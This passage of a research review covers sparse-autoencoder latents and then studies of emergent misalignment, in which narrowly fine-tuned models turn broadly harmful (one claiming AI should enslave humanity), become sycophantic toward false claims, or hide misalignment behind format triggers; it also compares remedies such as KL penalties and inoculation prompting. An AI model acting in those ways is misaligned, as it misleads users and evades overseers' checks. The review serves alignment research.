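But counting joint firings can miss related latents, because latents that cover different parts of a curve may almost never be active together. For example, the Monday and Tuesday latents fire on different tokens, and the hub probably links them in one group. Bhalla and colleagues use a statistical model that also counts a strong tendency not to fire together as a sign that two latents belong together.

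*Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) proposes changing the SAE itself so that related latents fire as a group. The paper reports sets of latents with similar directions in existing SAEs for GPT-2. The median set had about 2.2 latents for each dimension needed to describe most of its variation, so several latents were sharing a simpler structure.

Clarke and colleagues suggested that the strength of a day's latent in the weekday ring might represent certainty, because it fires more strongly on "Friday" than on "Fri". *Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) tested a related idea in Llama 3.1 8B with sentences that varied in how definite they were about the day. When a sentence gave two days equal weight, the activations were 21 to 27 per cent closer to the centre of the ring than when it named one day definitely. They stayed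 near the spoke of one day or the other instead of moving into the space between.

This result fits the suggestion about certainty, though it comes from a different model and from activations studied directly, without an SAE. It also shows that uncertainty need not appear as a blend of the alternatives, the form Clarke and his co-authors proposed for "how".

Bhalla, Gupta and Chanin, each writing with colleagues, do not cite the co-occurrence study, even though Chanin had earlier written a paper on absorption with Bhatnagar and Bloom. Where the three groups' findings agree with Clarke's, they probably reached them independently.

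### Doubts about usefulness

Even a well-understood SAE may not be the best tool. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) compared SAEs with linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained directly on a model's activations. The probes detected chosen concepts better, even with very few training examples. Some of the SAE latents that best predicted a concept had wrong labels or no apparent connection to it. The SAEs' one advantage was that they can separate many features that bear on a task, whereas a probe gives a single overall direction.

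SAEs are also more useful than probes for exploration, because the researcher does not need to know in advance what to look for. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) used latents to search collections of text for concepts that tend to appear together, and found more genuine pairs than the comparison methods did. Such pairs complicate research on the model itself, since two latents may fire together only because their subjects often occur together in the text. The Jaccard score cannot distinguish these pairs from latents that jointly represent one concept.

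## Training new abilities without spreading unwanted behaviour

At SPAR, Clarke moved from studying how a model represents things to studying how training changes its behaviour. A model fine-tuned to learn one thing may also learn others that its developers did not intend.

### Emergent misalignment

A striking example is emergent misalignment, broadly harmful behaviour that appears after fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned language models to write insecure code, and the models then behaved badly in ways unrelated to code. According to Nature Asia's Japanese summary of the paper (2026), OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote insecure code more than 80 per cent of the time after the training, and about 20 per cent of its answers to a set of unrelated questions were misaligned,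 up from 0 per cent. In some answers it wrote that AI should enslave humanity.

Training data that look less obviously bad can also spread unwanted behaviour. Jorio Cocola, one of Clarke's co-authors, had earlier found that a model trained on risky economic decisions came to prefer conspiracy-theory media. Azarbal and colleagues call those data apparently benign, but a reader objected that the data also included general risk-taking against conventional advice, which makes a preference for contrarian media less surprising.

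Developers may want to train on risky data anyway. For instance, modest power-seeking might help a model manage workers but would be dangerous elsewhere. Developers can add examples of good behaviour, or alignment data, but they can't write examples for every situation in which the bad behaviour might appear. Azarbal, Clarke and their co-authors therefore limited themselves to less than a quarter as much alignment data as training data, and it covered few of those situations. Their goal, which they called selective generalization, was for the model to learn the task, extend the new ability to related tasks and stay aligned everywhere else.

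### Seven methods

Fine-tuning normally minimises the cross-entropy loss, L_CE, which is high when the model gives the training text a low probability. If T is the task data and A the alignment data, the simplest method is to mix them:

L = L_CE(T ∪ A)

A variant gives the alignment data extra weight, λ:

L = L_CE(T) + λ L_CE(A)

Both versions train the model to imitate the example responses in A. The KL penalty instead keeps the model close to its original behaviour on the prompts in A:

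L = L_CE(T) + β · E[D_KL(p_tuned ‖ p_original)]

E is the average over those prompts, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The KL divergence compares two sets of probabilities, P and Q:

D_KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ P ln(P/Q)

Suppose the original model agrees with a false claim with probability 0.1 and the tuned model with probability 0.6. With the tuned model first, as in the group's formula, the divergence is 0.6 ln(0.6/0.1) + 0.4 ln(0.4/0.9), or about 0.75 nats, the unit for natural logarithms. With the original model first, it is 0.1 ln(0.1/0.6) + 0.9 ln(0.9/0.4), or about 0.55 nats. The group's order suits the problem because it most heavily penalises responses that the tuned model gives often but the original model rarely would, and newly acquired bad behaviour consists of such responses.

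The group also tried five more elaborate methods:

- **Representation constraint:** This penalises changes in the model's internal activations on the alignment data.
- **Gradient projection:** Each training step follows a gradient, the direction that reduces the loss fastest. This method removes the part of the task gradient that lies along the alignment gradient, so a small step should leave performance on the alignment data roughly unchanged.
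- **Direct preference optimization (DPO):** The model trains on pairs of responses and learns to favour the better one in each pair.
- **Safe LoRA:** LoRA is a cheap form of fine-tuning that trains a small add-on and leaves the original weights alone. Safe LoRA adjusts the add-on using the difference between an aligned model and the same model before alignment training.
- **O-LoRA:** This trains separate add-ons for the task and for alignment, and penalises overlap between them.

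The post's summary counts seven methods because it treats the two kinds of mixing as one. The appendix describes them separately, so it has eight headings.

### Bad medical advice

In one experiment, the group trained Qwen3-8B, a model from Alibaba, on harmful medical advice. They wanted it to give bad advice on medical questions and behave well on all others. The bad medical advice stood in for any behaviour that is useful in one setting and harmful outside it.

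The alignment data were about 300 examples of helpful, honest and harmless responses (221 according to the appendix). Another language model, GPT-4.1-nano, scored the answers from 0 to 100. Qwen3-8B never scored below 80 before the group trained it, so they counted any lower score as misaligned. This strict threshold makes the results hard to compare with those of studies that count only much worse answers as misaligned.

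Mixing in the alignment data did not help, and general alignment fell slightly. Giving the data more weight improved alignment, but the model then learned less of the medical task. The KL penalty and DPO gave the best trade-offs between the two, and longer training with the KL penalty improved its trade-off further. Safe LoRA did worse than the other methods on the plot, and O-LoRA did so badly that the group left it off. Results varied little from run to run.

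A reader asked how good examples could have made the model worse. The group replied that the example responses did not come from Qwen3-8B and that some were good only compared with the rejected alternatives. Mixed training teaches the model to copy these responses, whereas the KL penalty keeps it close to its own earlier answers, so the comparison was partly a test of a poor dataset. A more varied set of safety examples worked better when mixed in, and the group agreed that repeating the experiment with responses from the original model would be valuable.

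### Sycophancy from correct arithmetic

For the other experiment, the group built a dataset of greatest-common-divisor problems and trained a Gemma model with 2 billion parameters on it. In some examples, the user asks for the answer. In the rest, the user proposes a correct answer and asks the assistant to confirm it, so the assistant always agrees. A model could learn from this to check the arithmetic or simply to agree.

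The Gemma model seems to have learned some of both. It became better at finding common divisors and at calculating remainders, a step in finding those divisors that the dataset never mentions. It also became more sycophantic, confirming more of the users' wrong claims about mathematics, capital cities and medicine, with the strongest effect in mathematics. The group counted only questions that the model answered correctly when asked directly, to rule out ignorance as the cause.

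The alignment data here showed the assistant correcting false claims about capital cities. The KL penalty and the representation constraint looked promising, but gradient projection had the best position on the plot. The group trained with six random seeds, and the 95 per cent confidence intervals were wide even for training on the task data alone, so the ranking of the methods is uncertain.

According to the post's summary, a simple KL penalty "outperforms more sophisticated methods". The medical experiment supports this, except that DPO did about as well. The divisor experiment does not clearly support it. In both experiments, methods that protected alignment better also tended to weaken the new ability.

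The group tried alignment data on different subjects, and only corrections about common divisors prevented sycophancy about common divisors. That is discouraging because a developer who knew where the bad behaviour would appear could write examples for it directly, so the method is most needed when the developer doesn't know.

### The colour task

To study this problem in a simpler setting, the group taught a Gemma model to name a colour given a point on a grid and a trigger word. The words came from seven categories, including animals, foods, positive emotions and random strings of characters. The model reached 100 per cent accuracy, including on points and words it had not seen.

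They then changed the colours for positive emotions and trained the model on nine such words, each with 20 points. It learned the new rule, and its accuracy on every other category fell to zero. The group calls this catastrophic forgetting, but a model that had forgotten the old rule and was guessing between colours would sometimes be right. A score of zero suggests that the model was applying the new rule everywhere, which is closer to what happens in emergent misalignment.

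Adding one word from another category to the training data usually restored accuracy for that word alone, but adding a single random string restored much of the accuracy on other random strings. With five words from one category, the improvement often spread to categories that the group had not added. Negative emotions, the category closest in meaning to positive emotions, recovered most slowly. Like the divisor result, this suggests that it may be hardest to protect the behaviour that most resembles what the model is being retrained to do.

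### Steering Weights and other loose ends

In his talk on the project, two months before the post, Clarke called the problem "spillover", the effect of training in one context on a model's predictions in many others. His abstract is more hopeful than the post and reports several strategies that improve generalization from limited alignment data, including "a novel method called Steering Weights".

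The post lists no method of that name and does not explain the omission, but it recommends that others try steering a model along "alignment" directions in its activations or parameters. In November 2025, *Steering Language Models with Weight Arithmetic* described a method along these lines. The researchers fine-tuned one copy of a model to show a behaviour and another to show its opposite, subtracted one set of weight changes from the other, and used the difference to edit the model. They used this method to reduce sycophancy, among other things, and their post links to the one by Azarbal, Clarke and colleagues. No public evidence shows that this is the method from Clarke's talk.

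The post also reports no results for gradient routing, Clarke's part of the project. It mentions the method only as an idea for future work, so whatever he found with it remains unpublished.

The group acknowledged that both datasets had an obvious bias. Anyone who read the divisor problems could notice that the user was never wrong and fix the data by adding some wrong answers. The experiments did not test the case where selective generalization matters most, which is when nobody notices the flaw. One reader, who knew alignment and evaluations but not this specialty, found the post "really dense" and wanted to know what the findings meant for AI safety more broadly. The criticism is reasonable, since the formulas are in an appendix and the main results are a set of plots.

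### Does the KL penalty hold up?

Azarbal and colleagues cite independent support from another group, which had already tried a KL penalty when training a model on bad medical advice. That group's paper, *Narrow Misalignment Is Hard, Emergent Misalignment Is Easy* (2025), reports that after ordinary fine-tuning on 6,000 examples, the model gave bad advice on about 60 per cent of medical questions and misaligned answers to about 40 per cent of general ones. Mixing good advice into the training data eliminated the general misalignment only when the model gave bad medical advice less than 5 per cent of the time. With a KL penalty, the model gave bad advice on up to 65 per cent of medical questions and no misaligned answers to the general ones.

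This confirms that the penalty can work better than mixing. It does not show that the penalty works with scarce data, because these researchers used GPT-4o to rewrite the medical examples for other subjects, such as finance, so their data covered a much broader range.

They also found that the narrow solution was unstable. When they removed the penalty and kept training on the bad advice, the model became broadly misaligned again. General misalignment fitted the training data better and required smaller changes to the weights. A model trained with a weaker penalty could appear safe until the researchers scaled up its weight changes, which revealed the misalignment.

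Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025), in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, tested a different version of the penalty, computed on the task data. This version needs no alignment data, but it directly opposes what the model is supposed to learn. The table gives some of their results as percentages. The arithmetic task changes the meaning of symbols such as + and ×, so the model has to stop using their usual meanings.

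| Method | Misaligned general answers | Misaligned medical answers | Correct on redefined arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 19.8 | 51.7 | 37.7 |
| KL penalty | 1.6 | 35.8 | 0.0 |
| Persona vector | 0.2 | 29.7 | 39.2 |
| Inoculation prompting | 9.8 | 52.5 | 38.4 |
| Random safe examples | 4.4 | 52.0 | 38.2 |
| Selected safe examples | 1.5 | 52.4 | 38.5 |

The KL penalty greatly reduced emergent misalignment but completely prevented the model from learning the new arithmetic. It did not lower the score on a more realistic task, answering questions in Faroese, where the model scored 44.6 per cent with the penalty and 41.6 per cent without it, in a single run each.

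The best method overall was to mix in carefully chosen safe examples. Kaczér and colleagues selected examples that were much more predictable for an aligned model than for deliberately misaligned ones, and removed refusals. They added about 270 examples to a training set of 5,400, or 5 per cent, which is about as many as Azarbal and colleagues used without success. So a few hundred examples can be enough if they are the right ones. But choosing them required a large collection of examples and several misaligned models for comparison.

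In June 2026, however, the KL penalty performed worst overall when Riché, Tan and colleagues compared it with other remedies in nine set-ups, even though they chose the best of three penalty strengths for each one. Their paper, *Inoculation Adapters*, cites the post by Azarbal, Clarke and colleagues as the source of the penalty.

They argue that tests like the medical experiment make the penalty look better than it is, because a method that suppresses all generalization will do well if the wanted behaviour is narrow. In their own tests, the wanted trait was also supposed to spread. For example, they trained a model on dangerous extreme-sports advice written in French, and wanted it to answer everything in French without becoming misaligned. A KL penalty on ordinary prompts discourages answering in French as much as giving harmful answers.

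The objection is a good one, but the penalty is best suited to a developer who wants a change in one area and none elsewhere. This helped it in the medical experiment and puts it at a disadvantage in tests of this kind. The divisor experiment falls between the two, because the group wanted mathematical ability to spread but did not need it to affect answers about capital cities.

### Rival remedies and hidden misalignment

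The main alternative is inoculation prompting. During training, the developer adds an instruction to show the unwanted behaviour, such as "You are an evil, malicious assistant", and removes it afterwards. Because the instruction already accounts for the bad behaviour, training is less likely to change the model's general character. Anthropic has used the technique in training its production models. The persona vector method in the table works similarly, by adding a direction for "evil" to the model's activations during training.

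Riché and colleagues put the unwanted trait into a LoRA add-on, which they attached during training and then discarded. On average, this gave a better trade-off than existing methods, although the confidence intervals were too wide to tell by how much. It also worked for traits that a prompt could not bring out, such as hate speech in a model trained to refuse it.

Some remedies may hide misalignment without removing it. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o on a mixture of 90 per cent insecure code and 10 per cent ordinary helpful conversation. The model gave misaligned answers to the usual test questions less than 0.4 per cent of the time, but the rate rose to 25 per cent when they told it to format its answers as Python strings, which resembled the code in its training. Later training on as many as 10,000 good examples did not solve the problem.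 After inoculation prompting, some prompts still triggered the bad behaviour, and even an instruction with the opposite meaning could do so.

It is unknown whether a KL penalty leaves such triggers. Dubiński and colleagues did not test one, and Azarbal and colleagues measured general alignment with the usual questions, which would probably have missed any triggers.

A simpler remedy is to stop training early. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) reports that models learning to write insecure code had, on average, mastered 93 per cent of the task before emergent misalignment appeared. In 71 per cent of cases, stopping in time prevented the misalignment while keeping at least 90 per cent of the task performance. Developers still have to detect the misalignment when it begins, and hidden triggers would make that harder.

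Stopping training early also means the model doesn't learn the last part of the task. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) tested whether different learning schedules could keep a model better aligned while fitting the training data equally well. They found no strong examples of this.

Surface features of the data can distort all these comparisons. In the experiments for *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a few good examples seemed to realign misaligned models almost at once, but most of the effect came from a difference in response length. After the researchers evened out the lengths, the models could become misaligned and realigned repeatedly. A similar difference could have affected the medical experiment, where the alignment data came from a separate source.

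Other researchers intervene before the risky fine-tuning begins. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) moves inoculation to this earlier stage. One version reduced misalignment outside the training subject from 41 to 17 per cent, about as well as inoculation prompting, but prompting did better within the subject. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) first train a model on documents that discuss how it is meant to behave. Two models given different documents can then learn different values from identical alignment training. This could help when alignment examples are scarce.

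AI systems can now do some of the search for remedies. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 develop training methods to reduce ten faults, including sycophancy and deception but not emergent misalignment. The agents worked with three to five tests for each fault, and their top method for each also improved results on a test they had never seen. When they had only one test to work with, the improvement did not generalize, much as corrections about capital cities had failed to prevent sycophancy about common divisors.
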